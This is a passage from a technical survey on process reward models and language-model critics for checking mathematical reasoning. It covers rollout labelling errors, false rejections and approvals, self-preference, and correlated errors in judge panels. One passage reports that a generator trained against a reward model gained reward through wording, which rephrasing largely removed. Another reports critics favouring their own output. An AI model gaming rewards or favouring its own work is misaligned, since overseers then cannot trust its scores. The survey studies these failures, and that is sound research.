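−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = y. A PRM trained on soft labels therefore learns to predict the share of completions that succeed. The method needs no human annotators, but it does need problems with known answers and a lot of computation. Eight completions for each step of a ten-step solution come to 80.

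### How rollout labels go wrong

The labelling procedure is itself a critic, so it has a false rejection rate and a false approval rate. Let s be the chance that a completion from a sound step reaches the right answer, and r the chance that a completion from a flawed step does. The hard label rejects a sound step only if all N completions fail, and it approves a flawed step if at least one succeeds. Because the model samples its completions independently,

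a = (1 − s)ᴺ

b = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

and J = (1 − r)ᴺ − (1 − s)ᴺ. As N grows, a falls and b rises, so the hard label becomes more lenient. The table shows this for a problem on which the model succeeds from a sound step 30% of the time and from a flawed step 5% of the time.

| Completions per step | Sound steps marked wrong (a) | Flawed steps marked right (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 0.25 |
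| 4 | 24% | 19% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 6% | 34% | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 56% | 0.44 |
| 32 | under 0.01% | 81% | 0.19 |

Using more completions improves these labels up to about six, then makes them worse. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared hard labels with their own manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With LLaMA2-70B generating the completions, the hard labels were 86% accurate at four completions and less accurate beyond that, which Wang and colleagues attributed to flawed steps being labelled correct. With only 160 steps, the 86% figure has a margin of error of about five points. The soft labels kept getting closer to the manual ones as the number of completions grew, but process reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

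The obvious fix of requiring more than one success produced worse PRMs when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried it for Alibaba's Qwen models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how they generated eight completions per step and raised the fraction that had to succeed for the step to be labeled sound, one eighth at a time. The higher the threshold, the worse the resulting PRM was at both locating errors and choosing among solutions. This may be because stricter rules reject more sound steps. If completions from a sound step succeed 30% of the time, a rule requiring four successes out of eight rejects that step 81% of the time.

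The labels also depend on the completing model, because s and r vary with the model as well as the step. Two models can therefore give the same step opposite labels. Suppose that a strong model reaches the right answer in 90% of its completions from sound steps and 50% of those from flawed ones. With eight completions per step, it almost never rejects a sound step, but it approves 99.6% of flawed ones. A weak model with rates of 5% and 1% approves only 8% of flawed steps but rejects 66% of sound ones.

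How much this matters depends on which of the two errors is more common. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that larger completing models gave better labels, and that a model did much worse if its training data left out the questions it had to complete. Xie, Xu and colleagues found no such benefit from size in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026). They compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with the human labels in PRM800K. Accuracy ranged only from 61% to 66.5%, and a general model with 32 billion parameters (63.1%) did slightly worse than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion (65.5%). The 2023 models probably erred mostly by failing to finish sound work, so extra ability helped, whereas newer models also repair much flawed work.

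### Where the wrong labels fall

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with four completing models: general Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each model wrote eight completions from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench. The study treated the first step from which all eight failed as the location of the error, and compared it with the location human annotators had marked. Each model also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch, to measure how often it could solve the problem unaided.

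When the rollouts placed the error too early, the problem was usually one the completing model rarely solved, and it had failed even when given sound steps. When the rollouts placed the error too late, the cases for the Qwen models clustered on problems that the model usually solved. This fits the idea that the model was repairing the flaw and failing only after further errors had accumulated. The late cases for the Llama models were spread more evenly. On problems that a model solved at least three quarters of the time, most of its wrong locations were too late, and most were off by only a few steps.

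Ding and colleagues report that, overall, 56.2% of solutions were mislabelled with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completing model and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their remedy, SCAN, changes which solutions get rollouts and how the results become labels. It keeps only problems that the completing model solves fairly often, treats every step as correct in solutions with right answers, and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers.

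SCAN then softens the labels just before the located error, where a late location is most likely to have hidden the real flaw. For the two steps before that location, the label is

min(soft label / success rate on the problem, 1)

Suppose the model solves a problem 75% of the time, and step 7 of a solution is the first from which every completion fails. If three of eight completions succeed from step 5 and one of eight from step 6, those steps get labels of 0.375/0.75 = 0.5 and 0.125/0.75 = 0.17, where the hard rule would have given both a 1. Steps 1 to 4 are further from step 7, so they keep their hard label of 1. Dividing by the success rate also makes labels from strong and weak models more comparable, so developers can mix them.

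After this treatment, the share of wrong labels fell to 19.1% for the Llama model and 29.4% for the Qwen model. Some of the drop must come from leaving out hard problems. The Qwen model started with a smaller share of wrong labels than the Llama model but ended with a larger one, probably because its errors were concentrated in the problems that SCAN keeps.

The paper's best-known result is a rise in F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower score is from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct prompted to act as a critic, with no PRM training. A fairer baseline is the same model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels, which scores 28.9. The SCAN model's 30-point gain over that baseline is still large, and it puts the model slightly above one trained on human labels from PRM800K, which scores 56.5. The two models make different mistakes, though. On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model locates more first errors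 than the PRM800K model (44.2% against 35.7%) but accepts far fewer of the correct solutions (47.8% against 87.3%).

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the new labelling rule. When Jia and colleagues applied SCAN's denoising to the older Math-Shepherd data, F1 rose only from 27.8 to 29.1. Ding and colleagues found in their own tests that softening the labels and dividing by success rate both helped, but they had generated new solutions to suit the completing model. The choice of solutions and problems probably accounts for much of the improvement.

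SCAN still mislabels solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step, marking every step as correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this, and the ProcessBench annotations suggest that such solutions are common on MATH problems, which SCAN uses as its training questions.

### Discounting repaired steps

The January 2026 method from Xie and colleagues handles repairs by having a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, check each completion that reached the right answer for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If there is one, the completion counts as a failure for the labelled step. In the cosine example, the one successful completion from step 3 succeeded only by rejecting step 3's formula. Counting it as a failure leaves no successes out of eight, so the hard label becomes 0, which is correct.

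This discounting raised the accuracy of hard labels, measured against the human labels in PRM800K, for every completing model tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, and to 71.0% with a larger judge. But because discounting can only lower the number of successes, it can turn a false approval into a correct rejection but can't correct the false rejection of a sound step from which every completion failed. Xie and colleagues point out that a judge can't easily fix those cases either, since a later failure contains no evidence about whether the earlier step was sound.

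They therefore use the PRM to revise the remaining labels. After an initial round of training, the PRM scores every step in its training data. If a score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again on the revised data. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds. For example, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.9 would enter the next round with a label of 0.9.

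On ProcessBench, average F1 was 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after discounting repaired steps and 57.4 after the revisions. In one worked case, the PRM trained on plain rollouts gave 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, and the final PRM gave it 89. In another, the score for a step that wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime fell from 89 to 36.

During the revision stage, a PRM that is consistently wrong about some kind of step will overwrite good labels with its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain after discounting, so when the PRM's prediction differs strongly from a label, the label is more likely to be wrong. Their own figures give this argument little support, because 31% of the labels produced with the completing model and judge they used for training still disagreed with the human ones. A better argument for revision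 is that F1 rose in every round.

Nearly all of that rise came from better performance on flawed solutions. On OlympiadBench, the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, while the share of correct solutions it accepted stayed at about 60%. The revision stage was meant to relabel sound steps that had been marked wrong, but the final PRM still rejects about 40% of correct solutions on these problems.

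### Keeping labels that two methods agree on

Zhang and colleagues instead discarded doubtful labels. They took 860,000 solutions with rollout labels and had a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge them step by step. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained after this consensus filtering.

Rollouts mislabel a step when the completing model fails after a correct step or repairs an incorrect one, while a judge mislabels a step when it misreads it. A wrong label survives the filter only if both methods make the same mistake, so the remaining labels should be more accurate. Some errors will remain, particularly here, because the judge and the completing models come from the same family and may share weaknesses. The filter probably also removes many of the hardest problems, where the two methods are most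 likely to disagree.

A PRM trained on the filtered 40% did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, but at that scale it did only about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to 3 million solutions, kept half of them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM that had an average F1 of 73.5.

The table compares PRMs built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models. The middle columns give results on OlympiadBench, and the F1 is the average over all four ProcessBench sets.

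| Source of labels | Training solutions | First error located | Correct solutions cleared | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 440,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Newer Qwen rollouts | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |
| Rollouts revised by Xie and colleagues | 128,000 | 35.8% | 60.5% | 57.4 |
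| Rollouts denoised by Ding and colleagues | 197,000 | 44.2% | 47.8% | 59.1 |
| Consensus of rollouts and judge | 1,500,000 | 55.7% | 85.5% | 73.5 |

The datasets differ in size and problems, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Three of the PRMs were trained on rollouts by Qwen models without a full check by a judge, and they reject between 40% and 59% of correct olympiad solutions. Those trained on human or judge labels, or on the consensus, reject less than 15%. This gap would be expected if the completing models often failed to finish solutions to hard problems that were correct so far.

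Ding and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with 100,000 solutions and a different judge, QwQ-32B. Combining the judge with SCAN's labels instead of plain rollout labels raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8. Better rollout labels therefore still help when a judge checks them, and the 73.5 in the table is partly due to the larger dataset.

Before filtering, PRMs trained on hard labels performed about the same as those trained on soft labels, but after filtering they were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues reason that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label that gives a sound step 0.4 because the rest of the problem is difficult makes it harder for the PRM to tell sound steps from flawed ones.

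### Chance of success as a goal in itself

That argument holds only if a PRM should judge validity. The main defence of rollout labels is that they correctly measure the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of that chance. On this view, it is accurate to give a low label to a sound step from which the model is unlikely to succeed, or a high label to a flawed step that the model can easily repair.

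The estimate is noisy. If the true chance is 50%, the soft label from eight completions has a standard error of about 0.18, so 3/8 and 5/8 are both unsurprising. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* proposes treating the label as K successes in N trials instead of as the probability, so that the PRM doesn't learn the noise in one small sample. This noise shrinks as N grows, unlike the leniency of the hard label.

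A step can be valid without improving the chance of success, as in the last step of the cosine solution, which is true but not useful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes correctness as a judgement about the steps already written and value as a forecast about the steps to come, and reports evidence that the two "could be orthogonal". It cites DuaShepherd, a system that predicts each with a separate output and did better than a model predicting value alone. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two. Its PRM first checks a step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the results to judge whether the step is both correct and a good move towards the solution. Merging these into one prediction lowered the PRM's PRMBench score from 67.7 to 64.9.

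When a system must decide which unfinished solution to continue, the chance of success is more useful than whether the latest step is valid. A valid step may lead nowhere, and a small error may do little harm if the generator reliably corrects it. The estimate's dependence on the completing model, which Xie and colleagues count as noise, is then an advantage, provided that the same model will finish the chosen solution. An estimate made with a much stronger model would be too high.

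A related method rewards progress, meaning the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. If three of eight completions succeed before a step and six of eight after it, the step raised the estimated chance by 0.375. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a version by Setlur and colleagues that adds the progress under a second, reference model to the generator's own chance of success. A correct restatement of the previous line would earn almost nothing for progress.

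The evidence that rollout-trained PRMs are better at choosing among finished solutions is weak. Zhang and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight solutions on seven test sets. The one trained on rollouts averaged 65.9%, ahead of those trained on the judge's labels (65.3%) and human labels (64.9%), which reverses their order on ProcessBench. But the gaps are small, and a simple majority vote over the eight answers averaged 66.2%, higher than all three.

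This test also favours lenient PRMs, because it checks only the final answer and doesn't penalise approval of bad reasoning that reaches the correct one. Omni-MATH, the hardest set in ProcessBench, has 259 solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for a PRM trained on human labels and 56.0% for the one trained on the consensus labels. A step's chance of leading to the correct answer is therefore the wrong measure for checking a proof or telling a generator what to fix.

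How developers should combine a PRM's scores depends on what the scores predict. If each score is the probability that one step is valid, multiplying them or taking the lowest gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. If each score is instead the probability that the solution will succeed, multiplying them counts the same risk more than once, because each score already includes the risk in all the later steps. For example, if the scores rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1, their product is only 0.24, even though the last score is a 100% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels.

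### Step scores without rollouts

Several 2026 methods don't use completions. Jia and colleagues train a PRM on finished solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer is right. They assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. The PRM estimates the probability p that each prefix contains an error, and a weighted average of these probabilities is the prediction for the whole solution. The weights are proportional to exp(p/α), so prefixes with higher p count for more. If four prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and α is 1, the prediction is 0.65, between their plain average of 0.5 and their maximum of 0.9. Training compares the prediction with the final-answer label and adjusts all four probabilities.

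Taking the maximum would match the assumption more exactly, but when Jia and colleagues tried it, the PRM learned to judge only the complete solution, and its scores for earlier steps were meaningless. With the weighted average, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions reached an F1 of 40.2, against 27.8 with the rollout labels for the same data. The gain required no extra labelling, but the score is still far below the 56.5 from human labels. As with SCAN, right answers reached through flawed reasoning break the assumption.

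Gan and colleagues allow for such cases by modelling repair explicitly. For each step, their PRM predicts a break probability, that the step introduces an error into sound work, and a repair probability, that it resolves an earlier one. If g is the probability that the work was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

g(1 − break) + (1 − g) × repair

Suppose g, the probability that the work is sound, is 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.05. Then g drops to 0.19. If the following step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, g rises back to 0.75. A solution can therefore have a low score in the middle and still end with a right answer, which neither a hard rollout label nor the weakest-link assumption allows. The method uses human labels from a fifth of PRM800K, alongside a larger set of final-answer labels. In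 a search that used PRM scores to decide which partial solutions to extend, the method outperformed the consensus-trained Qwen PRM by 5.6% on average.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or known answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and take the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to that sign. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the score for each possible location of the first error. They score several solutions together, so the model can use the earlier ones as examples, and train the PRM to pick the locations with the highest joint score. Without a correction, the joint score was misleadingly high whenever every solution received the same error location.

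The resulting PRM scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four ProcessBench sets, from easiest to hardest. The same language model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when judging each solution separately. Training includes no outside check on the language model's verdicts, so its misjudgements can corrupt these labels, although failed or repaired completions can't.

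## Why language-model critics misjudge steps

A critic trained on rollout labels learns the mistakes in those labels. General-purpose models without this training also misjudge steps when prompted to check a solution. In these models, false rejections and false approvals have different causes, so a change that reduces one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### Inventing faults

CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic from 2024, was trained mostly on programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so there was nearly always a fault to find. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of each edited program. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint.

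They didn't remove this trade-off, but they built a search procedure to control it. The system types the opening mark of a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats, for four rounds in all. From the resulting 28 critiques, it chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

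The reward model is a separate model trained to predict the contractors' ratings. The length modifier is added to its score once for each passage a critique comments on. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 1.4 and comments on five. With a modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 2.2 to 1.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 2.9 to 2.6, and it will probably report more real bugs and more imaginary ones.

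Human reviewers working alone invented far fewer bugs than CriticGPT but missed more. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they didn't believe, their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues called the model's rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints "quite high", and they did not know which balance between catching more bugs and inventing fewer would be best for training.

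Many of CriticGPT's objections were still useful. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT objected to an answer, a contractor who read the objection found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second contractors who had no critique to read gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The other objections, about three quarters of them, did not substantially lower the rating.

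Theron's test of Claude Opus 5.5 showed that a newer model can review easy material and invent very few faults. Models still raise spurious objections in harder work, such as the economic theory research in *Theorist Toolbox*.

### Doubting work the critic could not have done

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what makes critics fail. They tested 15 models, each as both generator and critic, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers. The critics then judged up to eight solutions per problem from each generator without seeing the correct answer. Where possible, half of those solutions were right.

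As problems got harder, the critics accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi cite this study's false rejection rates, which were 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

According to Zhou and colleagues, much of this happens because a critic often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the generator's. On hard problems the critic's answer is frequently wrong, and 39.1% of the false rejections on those problems contained such a mistake. In the cosine problem, a critic that dropped the minus sign in its own working would get 28 and reject a correct solution that ended in 152.

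The 49.0% figure probably overstates how often critics reject sound reasoning, because the study counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was correct. In ProcessBench, annotators found errors in more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers. Some of the rejections on hard problems were therefore justified, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.6% and 49.0%.

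A critic that compares a solution with its own is also more likely to reject unfamiliar methods. The cosine problem has a shorter solution: 568 = 720 − 152, so cos 568° = cos(−152°) = cos 152°. This solution never uses 208°, and a critic whose own solution does may mistake the first line for an arithmetic error. There is less evidence for this cause, and much of it concerns final answers. Gupta and Joshi report that models specially trained as critics are more accurate overall than general models but fail to recognize valid variants of an answer.

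If critics fail because they can't solve the problem, more capable critics should judge better. Zhou and colleagues found that they do, but that the improvement is limited on hard problems. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a critic's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own success rate at solving problems. On problems the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at around 65% (J = 0.30). The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and for current frontier models the same ceiling, if it exists, presumably begins at harder problems.

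### Approving an argument that hangs together

Difficulty had little consistent effect on false approvals, but the strength of the generator had a large one. Qwen2.5-72B identified 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, and 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so the stronger generator's mistakes did not simply come from a harder set. Errors in the answer key may account for a little of the drop. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, and such cases would make up a larger share of a strong generator's few recorded mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had a language model recheck answers that the matching program had rejected, which should have removed many of these cases.

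A better explanation for why critics miss more of the errors made by strong generators is that these generators make different kinds of mistakes. Weak generators contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong, which a critic can spot from the text alone. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the incomplete list, so the critic has to think of the missing case to notice the omission. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for contradictions and basic errors in wrong solutions, and it found fewer of them as the generators grew stronger.

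How much a critic can contribute depends on the strength of the model that generated the solutions. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points because GPT-4o was better at removing the weaker model's errors. With strong generators, using GPT-4o as the critic improved results only slightly more than using Qwen2.5-7B.

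A critic may also approve a step because it only restates the reasoning instead of checking it. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about four consecutive positive even integers, x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, whose sum is a perfect square, y². One step writes 4x + 12 = y², rearranges this to 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8, and concludes that 4 must divide both y − 2 and y + 2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not been trained as a critic, restated the two claims and approved them without checking either. The paper counts the step as wrong. Its trained critic, also called DeepCritic, worked through the divisibility, found only that y must be even, and rejected the step for claiming too much.

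The example is less clear-cut than presented, because DeepCritic's objection fails to account for x being even. Since x is even, 4x is a multiple of 8, so y² leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 8. That restricts y to 2, 6, 10 and so on, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4. The step never mentions that x is even, so a critic could fairly object that it lacks a justification. But DeepCritic's stated objection is false, and a generator that acted on it would discard a true and useful fact.

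Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that PRM scores can depend more on how a solution is written than on its logic. After one generator had trained against a PRM, rephrasing its solutions removed 43% of the gain in reward.

A critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers can also approve flawed steps. If the answers match, it is unlikely to examine the argument, so it works much like an outcome check and misses errors that cancel out. Zhou and colleagues could not measure how often this happens because they graded solutions by their answers. In a proof, the conclusion is known from the start, so checking only the conclusion cannot reveal errors in the argument.

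### Self-preference and shared blind spots

Critics can also favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Such tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These differ considerably from checking the steps of a calculation, so the finding is a reason for caution about self-checking in mathematics but does not measure it.

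A model can favour its own work without recognising it. A generator that treats cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as true will write step 3 of the cosine solution, and the same model acting as critic will approve the step because it makes the same error. Rewording the solution before the critic reads it might help if the cause is recognition, but if the cause is a shared error, the system needs a critic that gets right what the generator gets wrong. One way to separate the two causes is to have several equally capable critics judge the same flawed steps, before and after rewording, and see whether the model that wrote the steps approves more of them than the others do.

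Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues that found critics from a different model family particularly effective. But using a critic from another developer may not fully avoid the problem of shared beliefs, because tests of critic panels show that models from different families also make many of the same mistakes.

### Why nine critics can be worth two

If critics erred independently, a majority vote would remove most of their errors. The hypothetical critic of whole solutions approves 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones. A majority vote among nine such critics with independent errors would lower those rates to 10% and 2%.

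*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of the 100 human annotators chose. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models had erred just as often but independently of one another, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

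Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of votes. If k critics have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation φ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all the critics fail on the same items. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine critics were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the number of critics k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so a panel of a hundred such models would still be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

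A simple model shows why the extra votes help so little. Suppose a quarter of wrong solutions are persuasive and the rest are clumsy, and each critic has an 80% chance of approving a persuasive one and a 13% chance of approving a clumsy one. Each critic then approves about 30% of wrong solutions, and the correlation between two critics' errors is about 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. A majority of nine rejects almost all the clumsy solutions but approves almost all the persuasive ones. Its false approval rate is therefore about 25%, rather than the 10% expected if the critics' errors were independent, and adding more critics would not lower it further.

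Developers also can't assume that a unanimous verdict is correct. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting votes by each model's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent errors.

Mixing models from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges on RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier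 models from different providers and 0.40 among Gemini models. The frontier judges were more accurate than the open-weight ones, but their remaining errors overlapped more. Combining the two groups added more independent evidence but didn't always give the most accurate majority vote.

Both studies asked for judgements about sentences or whole answers, not steps. People can also reasonably disagree about some of Kohli's ambiguous sentence pairs, so part of the shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. Ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes on RewardBench, where the right choice is fixed. The closest evidence for mathematical arguments comes from the early draft of the Manin constant proof, where Claude and GPT-6 models missed the same error.

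### Which way critics lean

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that language-model critics lean towards approval. They cite one that approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These rates are close to the hypothetical whole-solution critic's 30% and 20%. Gupta and Joshi also name an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which outputs a score. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues measured its error rates and those of two other scoring models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026).

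| Critic | Material | False rejections (a) | False approvals (b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model cited in the survey | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 32.4% | 21.6% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programs (APPS) | 23.3% | 53.0% | 0.24 |

Like AceMath-7B-RM, Llama3.1-8B-ORM rejects correct work more readily than it approves wrong work, so two of the three scoring models don't follow the supposed rule.

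AceMath's 2.0% false-approval rate probably understates how often it would approve errors that a generator makes by accident. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong GSM8K solutions by altering numbers in correct ones, which usually leaves a visible contradiction, the sort of mistake that critics catch most easily. Difficulty doesn't explain the 39.2% false-rejection rate, because GSM8K consists of grade-school problems. That rate depends at least partly on the threshold used to turn scores into verdicts. A lower threshold would have accepted more of the correct solutions but also more of the altered ones, so users of a scoring model can partly choose which kind of error it makes more often.

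Prompted critics have no such setting, and there is better evidence that they lean towards approval. While preparing DeepCritic's training data, Yang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge individual steps from PRM800K. It wrongly rejected 738 of 23,706 sound steps (3.1%) and wrongly approved 565 of 4,100 flawed ones (13.8%). Both rates are too low, because they come only from solutions on which a second round of critiques got every step right, but the false-approval rate was over four times the false-rejection rate. In Hard2Verify, too, most weak critics failed by approving nearly everything.

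Whether a prompted critic leans towards approval or rejection depends partly on whose work it reads. Qwen2.5-72B approved most wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B but rejected most of those from Llama-3.1-8B. A critic that is lenient on average may also reject a large share of the correct solutions to hard problems. Prompted critics therefore tend to approve fluent work by strong generators, but this tendency is a poor guide to how they will judge solutions to hard problems that they can't solve themselves.

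### Longer reasoning, reference answers and tools

Longer reasoning mainly helps a critic find errors it would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues trained DeepCritic to judge each step, then check it from another angle or review its first judgement. They built it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that had approved the divisibility step without checking it, and DeepCritic outperformed GPT-4o at locating errors. Longer reasoning reduces false rejections less reliably. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview located more first errors than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but also rejected far more correct solutions. Another reasoning model, o1-mini, did well at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions.

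Longer reasoning does not make critics more independent either. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, which requires little calculation, so reasoning may help more in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning helped the critics in their study, but reasoning models still had more trouble recognising correct solutions when problems were hard and mistakes when the generator was strong.

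With a reference answer, the critic doesn't need to solve the problem itself. This should prevent many of the false rejections caused by the critic's own wrong answers, which made up 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, but it can't do much about the rest. A reference also changes which error is more common. On MATH-500, a simple program that compared final answers with the reference made no false approvals and 10.4% false rejections, compared with 33.6% and 16.2% for the language model in the table. The two checkers differ in more than the reference, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the reference's effect.

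Answer-checking programs fail mostly on wording and notation. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, these programs recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. A language model can recognise that two expressions mean the same thing, so it is useful for rechecking answers that a program rejects, but neither check shows whether the steps are sound.

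Tools give a critic evidence independent of its own judgment. Running a program can expose a bug that both the generator and the critic would have missed, but only if a test triggers it. Gupta and Joshi report that 15.3% of one set of model-written programs passed the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, but failed an extended set. Inspection showed that only about half of such programs were wrong; the extended tests had falsely rejected the others. If a language model writes the tests, it can make its errors there instead. In one study, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair a weak test suite rejected the known correct program.

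Formal proof checkers such as Lean are stricter still. They accept a proof only if every step follows, so the remaining errors are mostly in the translation from ordinary mathematics. If a model translates "n between 0 and 180" as a condition that no number can meet, Lean will correctly verify the proof even though the translated statement applies to no numbers. One system in the survey translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, and 84.5% of the answers it approved were right.

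## What wrong feedback does to revision

A critic's mistake changes a solution only if the generator acts on it. When the critic wrongly objects to a correct solution, the generator may keep the solution or revise it and make it wrong. The generator may also fail to fix a real error that the critic has pointed out. Whether a revision loop raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends on how the generator responds as well as on the critic's error rates.

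### A model with two states

Suppose every solution is either right or wrong. In each round, the generator revises the solution only if the critic rejects it. The critic rejects right solutions at rate a and approves wrong ones at rate b. Let k be the chance that a right solution stays right after a revision, and f the chance that a revision fixes a wrong one.

A right solution turns wrong only if the critic rejects it and the revision breaks it, which has probability a(1 − k). A wrong solution turns right only if the critic catches it and the revision repairs it, which has probability (1 − b)f. If a share p of solutions is right before the round, the share afterwards is

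p[1 − a(1 − k)] + (1 − p)(1 − b)f

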